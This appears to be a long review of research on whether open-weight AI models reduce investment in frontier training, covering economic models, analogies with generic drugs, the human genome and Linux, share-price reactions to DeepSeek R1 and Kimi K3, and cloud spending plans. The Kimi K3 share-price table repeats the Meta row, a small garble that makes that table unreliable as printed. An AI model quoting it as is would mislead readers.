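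Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, add later generations of AI models and estimate their economic model with data from Hugging Face. Owners such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek choose how open to make AI models of a given quality, and application developers then choose which one to build on, if any. Owners learn from the developers' work and use what they learn to improve their next AI model. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and conclude that owners publish their AI models mainly for the long-term benefits.

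Jamison and Yu infer the long-term part. They assume that owners choose the most profitable degree of openness, and they attribute any openness that immediate benefits can't explain to future gains. Their estimates therefore can't distinguish a company seeking future gains from one that publishes for prestige or to please a government. In their model, quality improves between generations through learning from users. The owner never decides how much to spend on training, so the model can't show whether a competitor's free release would reduce that spending.

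### Whether to build, and how good a model

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) includes a company's decision whether to develop a new model, given the best existing open one. If the company builds one, it either publishes the model permanently or keeps it closed for a period and sells access. It also decides how to divide its computing power among its own applications. Publishing brings in outside improvements that help those applications, but keeping the model closed brings in revenue sooner.

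Both small and large companies may profit from building a better model if the existing open model is modest, but only larger ones are likely to if it is good. A company with many applications of its own, such as Google or Meta, can profit from a better model without selling access to it. Habibi's result therefore matches Taylor's all-or-nothing result for companies that mainly sell models, and it supports the idea that open weights change who trains frontier models. A larger lead over the best open model also makes publishing less attractive. In Habibi's data on major releases, a 10-point lead on a 100-point benchmark is associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower likelihood of publication.

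*Navigating the Deployment Dilemma and Innovation Paradox* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to modeling Ball's claim directly. A closed developer chooses the price and quality of its model, and development costs rise with the square of quality. A deployer then either pays for the closed model or hosts an open one on its own hardware. It adapts whichever it picks and sells the finished product to end users. The effect on the closed developer depends on how the open-source community behaves.

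In one version, the open-source community commits to reaching a fixed fraction of the closed model's quality. The closed developer moves first, knowing that any improvement it makes will also improve the free alternative. In the numerical examples, if the open model is close in quality, the closed developer generally makes a worse model than it would without open-source competition, and cuts its price. The deployer then earns more on each sale and puts more work into adaptation, so the finished product gets better even though the underlying model is worse. Ball and Chilson could both cite this result, since frontier progress slows while applications improve.

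In the other version, the community chooses the open model's quality first and independently. The closed developer can no longer hold the open model back by improving more slowly, so it often makes a better model and charges less for it. But if the open model is good enough, the closed developer cannot attract the deployer and still make a profit, so it leaves the market. The best available model can then be worse than it was when the closed developer could barely stay in the market. Self-hosting also uses hardware less efficiently in this economic model, because each deployer needs its own equipment instead of sharing the developer's.

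The steady lag of open models behind closed ones looks more like tracking than independent development, which favors Ball. But Wu and colleagues' economic model has only one closed developer. If Anthropic held back to slow its imitators, OpenAI would take its customers, so holding back would be much less attractive than the economic model implies. A real developer can also train a better model and delay selling access to it, as Lambert expects. In the version where the community tracks the closed model, the deployer always ends up paying for the closed model, even if the open one is better. Many companies now run open models, so this version cannot fully describe the market.

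### Continuous investment and the race to be first

Two papers from late 2026 model several competing developers that choose how much to spend on capability. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), each developer buys computing power to improve its best model. Developers set a price when they release a version, and customers choose among the versions on sale based on capability and price. Customers can also choose an outside option, which in the data includes free services, small models and models that the authors could not match to benchmark scores.

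Unlike in Taylor's model, a better rival reduces the value of a further improvement as well as the profit from the existing model. An improvement raises a developer's sales by a certain percentage, which is worth less when a rival has already taken many of the customers. With prices held fixed, this holds for any version whose market share is below about 68 percent, and the largest estimated share is 47 percent. The same reasoning applies whether the rival is open or closed, so open weights reduce the incentive to improve models most when they add competition that closed developers were not already providing.

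Zhang and colleagues calculate that if every closed developer stopped improving its models, each would still lose about 40 percent of its market share to the outside option in a year. Developers therefore get a lower return on each improvement but must keep improving their models just to retain customers.

The paper also compares developers' investment with what would be best for everyone. Gains taken from rivals' profits lead a developer to invest too much, while customer benefits it cannot charge for lead it to invest too little. The profits taken from rivals are about 74 percent as large as the uncharged benefits, so developers invest too little on balance, assuming rivals do not change their strategies in response. A smaller gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model would lower the figure to 51 percent, which by this measure would make the shortfall in investment worse.

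Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives a slowdown from a different mechanism. In the model, each of several labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. The earlier a lab develops AI that is better than human experts in every field, the better its chance of winning a large commercial prize. Faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the value of every lab, but a racing lab considers only its own share of that risk.

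Gan then considers an ideal form of open source in which all labs publish their findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so working faster no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab also takes the whole risk into account, because its research moves every lab forward. In Gan's main example with three labs, the share of computing power used for capability research falls from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, and the time until superhuman AI grows from 18 to 69 months. These figures depend heavily on an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

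Gan's result doesn't depend on lost margins, because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' goals. Publishing weights also reveals much less than publishing every finding immediately would. Moonshot released K3 after finishing training, and a lab can publish one model while keeping its next one secret. Both delays restore part of the reward for being first. Gan's argument therefore applies better to a group of labs that share their research as they go than to today's open-weight developers.

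All three models that let developers choose how much to improve treat the cost or supply of computing power as fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues fix the cost of hardware, Zhang and colleagues fix the price of computing, and Gan assumes that the labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. The three models therefore can't show how demand for chips to run free AI models would change the cost of the next training run.

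## What happened in other industries when copying became cheap

Economic models can show why cheap copies might reduce investment but not by how much, though some measurements are available from other industries. People who worry that open-weight models will shrink training budgets can point to generic drugs, which undercut the companies that pay for medical research, while those who expect money to move into hardware can cite Linux, a free operating system that runs on servers worldwide.

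### Generic drugs

Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares open-weight models to generic drugs because both hold down prices. In Alderson's account, a drug company facing a generic cuts its price to nearly the generic level and focuses on developing new treatments that are more advanced than the generic. If so, cheap copies give a company a reason to keep investing.

Taking a drug from trial preparation to market takes about 12 years, according to *Can Competition Hurt Innovation?* (2015), an article from ITIF, a US technology policy institute. The cost is almost $2.6 billion by one estimate, which critics dispute. A generic manufacturer avoids most of this cost because it only has to show that its version is equivalent to the original. US law compensates the original developer by delaying generics. For most new chemical drugs, nobody can sell a generic version for five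 years after the original's approval, and patents can block one for longer.

Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2014), in *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*, measured how generics affected new research in the United States from 1998 to 2010. For each type of drug, they counted the new compounds that each company brought into preclinical development or the first phase of human trials, and calculated how much of the market generics held compared with the company's own brands. In their 2022 revision, a 10 percent rise in that share, for example from 50 to 55 percent, was associated with 6.7 percent fewer new compounds from the company in that market a year later.

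Causation could run the other way, because a company that runs out of ideas in one field starts fewer projects there, and generics gain ground as its old patents expire. To deal with this, Branstetter and colleagues looked at generics that arrived early because their makers had challenged a patent. Such challenges rose from one in 1994 to 230 in 2010, largely because of court decisions and rule changes that had little to do with any company's research. This method gave an effect of 12 to 14 percent, compared with 3 to 7 percent for most of their other methods. For whole markets rather than individual companies, the figure was only 1.1 percent.

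The total number of new compounds in early development still rose over the period. Companies moved their research to diseases with fewer generics and toward biologics, which are drugs made of large, complex molecules and had no generic competition in the United States until 2015. The revised paper supports this narrower conclusion, whereas ITIF had summarized the 2014 draft as showing that drug development falls after generics arrive.

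Companies that had recently introduced the most drugs in a market barely reduced their research there in response to generics, so nearly all the decline came from weaker companies. Generics also had no clear effect on research into drugs for epilepsy, depression and psychosis, where doctors are reluctant to switch a patient who is doing well. If AI follows this pattern, open weights will discourage investment more among developers that are already behind than at OpenAI or Anthropic, and will matter least for products that customers hesitate to replace, such as coding agents. But the sample leaves out companies that had no approved drug, many of which depend on outside investors, as the leading AI start-ups do.

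Generics had no significant effect on drugs in the later, more expensive trials. A company that has already spent heavily on a promising drug usually finishes developing it. Similarly, an AI developer would probably complete a training run or data center that was well under way, so any effect of open weights should appear first in plans for later projects.

The biggest difference between drugs and AI is how soon a copy appears. A drug company has at least five years, while Mozilla estimates about four months for closed AI models. Patents also don't stop a competitor from training its own model to do the same work. Both differences suggest that copying could hurt AI investment more than generics hurt drug research. AI developers may also have fewer markets to move into where they don't face a copy. A company whose heart drug is copied can still develop cancer drugs, but a free general-purpose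 model competes in programming, translation and legal work at once.

AI developers are also safer than drug companies because new open-weight models will keep appearing only as long as somebody pays to train them. Once a patent expires, a generic manufacturer can copy the drug without a research program of its own, but Moonshot had to pay for a frontier-scale training run before it could publish Kimi K3. Alderson notes that open-weight developers are commercial companies with expensive models to train, and that several have tightened their licenses or stopped publishing some models.

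### The human genome

Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that everyone can build on a published model has a parallel in genetics. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began sequencing all human DNA in 1990 and gave its results away. Celera, a private company founded in 1998, planned to sequence the genome within three years and sell access. It published a draft in 2001, but companies needed a license from Celera to develop products from a gene until the public project had sequenced that gene too. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

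*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) tested whether Celera's restrictions held back later work. Celera had controlled 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes for up to two years. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 percent of Celera's genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

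Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted medically important genes first. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and she found no sign in earlier research that it had released the more promising ones first. Scientists' knowledge of the effects of the genes released in 2003 stayed about a year behind. Across all her methods, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent.

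Bhaven Sampat and Williams later found a different result for gene patents, which on average had no important effect on later research or products. They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications, and also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others. The most likely reason for the difference is access to the data. The patent applications made the gene sequences public whether or not they succeeded, while Celera let people see its data only if they agreed not to redistribute it or use it commercially without a further deal.

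A closed AI model is more like Celera's database than like a patented gene, because its weights stay secret. Williams's result therefore supports the view that publishing weights leads to more research and products. It is weaker evidence on whether anyone will pay for the next frontier model, because scientists needed to sequence the human genome only once, while AI developers have to pay for a new model every few months.

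Celera's sales also show that customers will pay for something they expect to get free later. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for its data, although they knew all of it would be public by 2003. Craig Venter, who led Celera, explained that "they didn't want to wait for it." A bank or law firm might likewise pay for the best closed model even if an equally good free one is only months away. But with a lead of months rather than two years, the developer has less time to earn money from the model.

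Williams did not test whether Celera entered the race because it hoped to sell data. If it did, the company's restrictions may have done more good than harm, because the whole genome would have been sequenced sooner. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its completion date up from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit Celera for that. But taxpayers were funding the public project's free version, so losing sales to Celera could not put the project out of business.

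### Competition and the incentive to get ahead

Drugs and genes are unusual markets. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, looked for a more general pattern in 311 British companies across 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They treated an industry as more competitive when its companies had lower profit margins. Innovation rose with competition until margins were down to about 5 percent after operating and financing costs, then fell as competition increased further.

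To explain this, Aghion and colleagues imagine an industry with two companies that are either level or one step apart. When they are level, fiercer competition reduces both companies' profits, so each does more research to pull ahead. When one is behind, fiercer competition leads it to do less research, because it would earn less by catching up.

The model also includes free copying, which makes it useful for thinking about open weights. While the companies are level, each advances at the rate

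n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h.

Here π₁ is the profit of a company that is ahead, and h is the rate at which a follower catches up by copying, without doing any research. Δ is the share of the leader's profit that a company gains by pulling ahead, and it increases with competition. Research by level companies, n₀, rises with Δ and falls with h, so competition increases it and copying reduces it. Open weights bring more of both competition and copying.

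The table shows an invented case with π₁ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.75. A follower that does no research waits an average of two years for a copy when the copying rate is 0.5 a year, and three months when it is 4.

| Copying rate per year | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances per year by each company while level | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Share of time the companies are level | 21% | 42% | 85% | 96% |
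| Frontier advances per year | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

In this case, slow copying speeds up progress at the frontier because companies draw level more often and then compete to get ahead. When copying is fast, a lead ends too soon to be worth much, so progress slows. A lag of a few months between closed and open models would put AI toward the right of the table, where Ball's argument holds.

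But the benefit of slow copying depends on a doubtful assumption. In the model, a follower can never be more than one step behind, so a company that is ahead gains nothing from further research and stops doing it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep training new models while they lead the open ones, so they need less pressure from copying to keep investing than the companies in the model do.

The British data are also limited because they measure results, in the form of patents, while the dispute over open weights is about spending. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead, they found the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. It is also hard to place AI companies on the curve, because the study calculates profit margin after research and other operating costs, and an AI developer can have a high gross margin while losing money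 overall.

Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, reviewed the studies that followed. They think the upside-down U "has held up reasonably well", though Rachel Griffith is not a neutral judge because she co-wrote the original paper. Some later results don't fit that pattern. As competition increased, innovation fell in one study of US data and rose in one of Spanish data. Overall, they judge that competition encourages innovation more often than it discourages it.

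A study of illegal price-fixing in Griffith and Van Reenen's review is more relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic. Kang examined US cartels that the government had prosecuted and found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after they ended. Kang argues that high prices gave the companies money for research that they would otherwise have struggled to raise. Lambert's argument about closed developers' margins relies on the same reasoning. But Griffith and Van Reenen also cite research showing that innovation increased substantially after the US government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T.

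### Linux

Linux is the most encouraging example for people who think hardware sellers will pay for free AI models. Linus Torvalds released the first version of its kernel, the core of the operating system, in 1991, and volunteers wrote much of the early code. Companies later took over most of the work. IBM announced in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. By 2017, according to the Linux Foundation, unpaid developers contributed less than a tenth of the changes to the kernel. The largest corporate contributor was Intel, which sells processors for the servers that run Linux.

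IBM made its money from servers and consulting, and Red Hat from support for a product that customers could download for free. IBM bought Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019, so investors saw value in services around free software. Sun Microsystems, which sold expensive servers with its own version of Unix, lost customers to cheaper machines running Linux before Oracle bought it in 2010. Customers still spent money on hardware, but much of it went to different hardware companies.

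How much Linux added to total hardware spending is less clear. The internet was growing quickly and processors were getting cheaper in the same years, so companies would have bought many more servers anyway.

Linux was also much easier to fund than a frontier model. Thousands of programmers can each improve a small part of the kernel, and a company can contribute by assigning a few engineers. A training run needs one very large payment before anyone knows how good the model will be. The Linux license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes, so one company's improvements are available to all the others. The MIT license that DeepSeek uses has no such requirement.

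Intel kept contributing to Linux even though the work also helped AMD, a direct competitor whose processors run Linux too. This weakens the objection that chip companies won't fund free models because their rivals would also benefit. But Intel made only about an eighth of the changes to the kernel in 2017, while Nvidia might have to pay for the entire training run if it wanted a new free model at the frontier.

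## Share prices and data-center spending after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices offer some direct evidence about AI, whereas drugs, genes and Linux are only analogies. Chinese companies released two models close to the best closed ones, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, and technology shares fell within days each time. Because those falls reflect only changes in investors' forecasts, this section also uses the largest technology companies' spending plans to show what happened to data-center construction afterwards.

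### How an event study works

A share price depends on the profits that investors expect a company to make over many years. When news surprises them, the price moves within minutes or days, long before the profits do. An event study uses this to estimate how far one piece of news changed investors' expectations. The researcher picks a window of trading days around the news and uses earlier data to work out how the share would normally have moved with the rest of the market. The remainder is the abnormal return:

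abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is its usual daily return when the market is flat. A share with an α of zero and a β of 1.5 would normally fall 3 percent on a day when the market falls 2 percent. If it falls 10 percent instead, its abnormal return is −7 percent. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns in the window.

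*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies this method to 29 releases of leading models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It estimates each share's normal behavior from data 250 to 30 trading days before the release, so that the release can't distort the estimate. On average, shares in the companies most exposed to AI did better around these dates than shares in the least exposed ones, which makes the falls in AI shares after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 unusual.

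The method works best when the news is a surprise, comes at a known moment and doesn't coincide with other news. It is harder to apply to AI because Nvidia and the big cloud companies make up so much of the US market that subtracting the market's return also removes part of the effect.

Ball's prediction is about spending, but share prices also reflect profits. Nvidia's share price is a reasonable guide to expected spending on AI hardware because AI chips bring in most of its revenue, but cloud companies' share prices are a poor guide. In late July 2026, Microsoft reported strong results and left its spending plan unchanged, and its shares rose by as much as 10 percent in after-hours trading. In *微软未上调2026年资本开支指引，盘后拉涨*, 李 attributed the jump partly to relief that Microsoft was not planning to spend even more. Investors worried about high spending might welcome an open-weight model that led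 Microsoft to build less.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, and share prices barely reacted for most of that week. By Sunday, January 26, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. On Monday Nvidia fell 17 percent and lost $589 billion in market value, which Opening Bell Daily called the biggest one-day drop ever for a stock. Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, fell 17.4 percent and AMD 6.4 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shock in the U.S. Stock Market Over China's Low-Cost, High-Quality AI Development*. The selling spread to electricity companies (Hansen and Alpert 2025, *AI Stock Rout*), presumably because investors had expected data centers to buy a lot of power.

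Investors were mainly worried by R1's low cost. Fortune (2025) reported that interest had grown over the weekend in a model that was cheap and ran on less advanced chips. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Stanford's AI Index estimated training costs of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If developers could train such good models for so little, forecasts of chip sales looked far too high.

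Analysts later questioned DeepSeek's figures. The $5.6 million figure came from a technical report dated December 27, 2024, a month before the sell-off. Investors either overlooked this public number for weeks or took it seriously only once R1 and its app became popular. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with the assumption that prices respond quickly to news.

*Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported that analysts called the fall overdone the next day. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 percent that Tuesday and closed at a new record in June. Chip sales did not drop as feared. Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. But a share price recovery over several months also reflects everything else investors learned in that time, so it can't show that they were wrong about R1.

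### Who gained from R1

*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper, is the most detailed event study of R1 and covers companies that use AI as well as those that sell it. Leaving out AI providers and hardware makers, Zhao compared US companies that had mentioned generative AI in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls with those that had not. Over the six trading days from January 21 to 28, the abnormal return was about 1.2 percentage points higher for the companies that had mentioned it, worth roughly $200 billion in market value across the 733 companies in that group.

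A separate sample combined seven large companies that Zhao classed as AI providers, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, with makers of computers and electronic equipment. The average abnormal return in this sample was −4.6 percent. Together, the results suggest that investors expected customers to gain part of what sellers lost, as in the example based on Krishnan's function.

Zhao also found some evidence that the published weights mattered, not just the low price. A downloaded model keeps data in-house, so companies with more secrets to protect should gain more. The gains were indeed larger in companies that spent heavily on research, had close competitors or provided business and personal services. Companies short of money also gained more, but the same would be expected with a cheap closed model.

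The study examines a single event, so any other news that favored companies that use AI in the same week would look like an effect of R1. To check for this, Zhao repeated the test on the six trading days before the release and, separately, with companies that had talked about tariffs instead of AI. Neither test showed an effect. The shares of companies that use AI also kept their gains over the following month.

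The result for AI sellers is harder to interpret because President Trump presented a $500 billion data-center project led by OpenAI in the same six days. This was good news for chip companies, and without it the average loss might have been larger.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026, and share prices fell at once. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), by Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares this sell-off with the one that followed R1. The table gives the change in price from the close on the first date to the close on the second, without adjusting for moves in the wider market.

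| | R1: January 24 to 27, 2025 | K3: July 15 to 17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |

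The two columns are less alike than they look in the Nasdaq 100 row. The first covers one day of trading, since January 24 was a Friday and January 27 a Monday, while the second covers two.

After K3, the shares of two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell the most. Both publish open-weight models, and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3. Taboga thinks investors treated R1 as news about the cost of making AI, and K3 as news that one more company could supply nearly the best AI at the usual price. K3 cost $2,437 to run on one standard set of tests, compared with $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol. R1 had offered a much larger discount, with a list price for output less than a twentieth of that of OpenAI's comparable model.

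Zhipu's share price fell 35 percent in two days, which is too much to blame on the general market, so this is the most convincing result in the table. It also extends Ball's argument about closed developers to open-weight ones. A new open-weight model can take customers from them too, and a lower share price makes it harder for them to raise money for their next training run.

Taboga argues that Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi lost little, or even gained, because they have other businesses that benefit from AI. This explanation fits the American companies less well, since Alphabet and Meta fell further than Nvidia despite having enormous businesses outside AI models.

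OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most for Ball's prediction, had no listed shares, but cryptocurrency exchanges offer futures tied to their expected value after they go public. OpenAI's fell 5.0 percent and Anthropic's 1.8 percent, which was less than the fall in the Nasdaq 100. This suggests that investors did not think K3 had done much damage to Anthropic's future profits, though the prices are not very reliable because few people trade these futures.

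Other news in those two days makes every number in the K3 column uncertain. Fighting between the United States and Iran had escalated again, companies were reporting their quarterly results, and investors were already selling chip shares. MarketWatch quoted Steve Hou, a researcher at Silicon Data, on long-standing anxiety about rising capital spending and AI companies financing one another. Microsoft's shares barely moved after K3, but *微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元* (陆, 2026) notes that they fell 15 percent between June 1 and July 29. By July 31 chip shares were rebounding around the world.

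### Why falling chip shares settle little

On its own, the hardware argument implies that Nvidia's shares will rise when a developer releases a good open-weight model. They fell after the releases of both DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, which seems to support Ball's view.

Cheaper training would have pushed share prices down even if nobody had published weights. If OpenAI had announced in January 2025 that it had trained a model like R1 for $6 million and was keeping it closed, Nvidia's shares would probably still have fallen, because investors would have had the same reason to doubt their forecasts of chip sales. R1 combined a low reported cost with published weights, so we can't tell from Nvidia's share price how much each contributed to the fall.

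K3 should be a better test than R1 because it was not especially cheap. But MarketWatch reported that investors were also reacting to how little computing power Moonshot had needed compared with American developers, which had been the worry with R1 too. There was also a case for buying chip shares, because running K3 well takes Nvidia systems costing $4 million to $6 million per rack, the analyst Max Weinbach told MarketWatch. In South Korea, opinion was split over whether K3 would hurt or help the memory makers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, according to Financial News' *DeepSeek shock?* (2026).

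Even an event study unaffected by other news would measure only the net effect. If investors correctly expected training orders to fall by $10 billion and inference orders to rise by $8 billion, Nvidia's shares would dip slightly.

### Spending plans after R1

Companies' spending plans are easier to interpret than share prices because they don't require guessing what investors were thinking. On January 3, 2025, before R1, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its financial year ending in June. On January 24, after DeepSeek had published R1 but one trading day before the sell-off, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would spend $60 billion to $65 billion. Neither company cut its plan afterwards, and in April Meta raised its range to $64 billion to $72 billion.

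Alphabet and Amazon announced their 2025 capital spending plans in the first week of February, while the industry was discussing R1. Alphabet expected to spend about $75 billion, up from $53 billion in 2024, and Amazon about $100 billion, up from $83 billion.

The four initial plans total a little under $320 billion. 东方财富网's *一图看懂丨AI算力军备持续升温* (2026) puts the companies' actual spending for 2025 at $455.8 billion. The companies clearly spent far more than they had first planned, although the comparison is loose because Microsoft's $80 billion covered a different twelve months and only AI data centers. Investors who sold Nvidia on January 27 because they expected cheap training to reduce chip orders soon were wrong about the next year. But as with training budgets, growth alone doesn't refute Ball's claim.

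### Spending plans before and after K3

Charles Fitzgerald of the blog Platformonomics collects the spending plans that cloud companies give investors. The table combines figures from his *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) with Microsoft's third-quarter spending from EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). All amounts are in billions of dollars.

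| | Plan for 2026, in January | In July | In October | Spent, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210.2 |

Third-quarter spending was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. The October figures for Amazon and Alphabet match what their executives told investors that month. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate, so the January total is less certain than the others.

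Much of the increase in planned spending between January and July had nothing to do with K3. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026) reported Microsoft's figure of $190 billion in April. The more relevant changes came in the second half of July, within about two weeks of Moonshot's announcement, when Alphabet raised its plan by $15 billion, Meta raised the middle of its range by $2.5 billion, and Amazon also raised its plan. The companies had probably made most of these decisions before anyone outside Moonshot had tried K3, but they could have delayed the increases by a quarter if K3 had seriously worried them.

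Microsoft lowered its figure from $190 billion to $175 billion because of a change in accounting. 李 says that Microsoft revised how long it expects its data centers and offices to last, while 陆 says that more of its data-center leases will count as operating leases. These are probably two descriptions of the same change. A lease that covers most of a building's useful life counts as a purchase, and therefore as capital spending. If Microsoft assumes that buildings last longer, some leases no longer cover enough of that life and count as rent instead. Under Microsoft's old accounting, the July total for the four companies would have been $735 billion to $760 billion.

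Microsoft made a small cut to its 2026 capital spending forecast in October, to $170 billion, after some of its contracts to get AI chip capacity from other companies slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft did not blame weaker demand. IREN, which rents out AI computing power, also faced delays and postponed its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue to 2027. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the company to spend more than $50 billion in the last three months of 2026 and said growth would speed up after that.

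### What the totals hide

These companies do not report how much of their equipment trains models and how much runs them. CIO Dive reports that Microsoft said its spending on chips and other short-lived equipment in late 2025 was for several purposes, including cloud customers' demand, its own AI products, research and replacing old servers. A cloud customer might be running an open-weight model on those chips or training a closed one. Some of the companies' spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of its third-quarter spending, and much of the other $27.6 billion went to the rest of the company, including its warehouses and delivery network.

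If open weights led OpenAI to rent fewer chips for training and hospitals to rent more for inference, a cloud company could report the same capital spending.

The totals also respond slowly. A data center takes years to plan and build, and companies order chips long before they arrive. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. It had a further $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. The four companies must have decided on most of their third-quarter spending before K3. Their plans for 2027 should be better evidence of its effect, although they have already signed contracts for part of that spending. So far Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion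 dollars in total.

Shortages hide changes in demand as well. Microsoft said in late 2025 that it would be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. A company with customers waiting for chips can lose some of them and still spend as much as it planned, so a fall in demand would first shorten the waiting list. Shortages also raise prices. Microsoft's CFO, Amy Hood, named the higher cost of memory and storage as one reason for the company's faster spending growth in fiscal 2027, according to 金融界's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长 全年资本支出约为1700亿美元* (2026). Some of the extra money will therefore buy the same equipment at a higher price.

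The companies also have less cash left after running costs and capital spending. This free cash flow fell from a combined $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Hood expects Microsoft's free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027 but said the company would look for additional financing when that made sense. In early 2025 the four companies could pay for their data centers out of their own earnings, so they could ignore a bad week on the stock market. If they have to borrow more in 2027, lenders' doubts about AI profits will affect construction sooner, whether or not open-weight models cause those doubts.

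## Prices, usage and the finances of closed developers

Open weights can reduce training budgets only if customers accept open models as substitutes, closed developers then lose sales or cut prices, and their profits or funding suffer. Anthropic is one of the two most exposed developers, and its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing makes it possible to check much of this. Open models are now close enough to closed ones to take customers, and prices for ordinary work have fallen. But by November, four months after Kimi K3's release, neither the competition nor the lower prices had stopped Anthropic from raising a record amount of money.

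### How far open models trail

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap was not shrinking before K3's release. On September 1, after the release, Mozilla reported a gap of 5 points on the same index.

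Open models are further behind in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a visual reasoning test based on photos of IKEA furniture. The UK government's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

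Mozilla's own figure of about four months comes from the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It uses data from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The limit for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, and the best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one. The lag is the time closed models needed to grow by that factor:

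5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

The limit here is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which was 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A firm that needs nine successes out of ten would have to give open or closed models tasks much shorter than the eight hours in Mozilla's rule. The limit for open models was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though Mozilla calls its calculation simplified and Epoch's two estimates show no such trend.

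Open models can be much worse at keeping track of a lot of text, which long tasks often require. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent on finding several facts hidden in a million tokens, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. The difference can be tiny on shorter technical work. K3 scored 88.3 on a test of operating a computer terminal, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On professional work graded by experts, Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer its answer about 63 percent of the time. Most of these scores come from the companies that sell the models.

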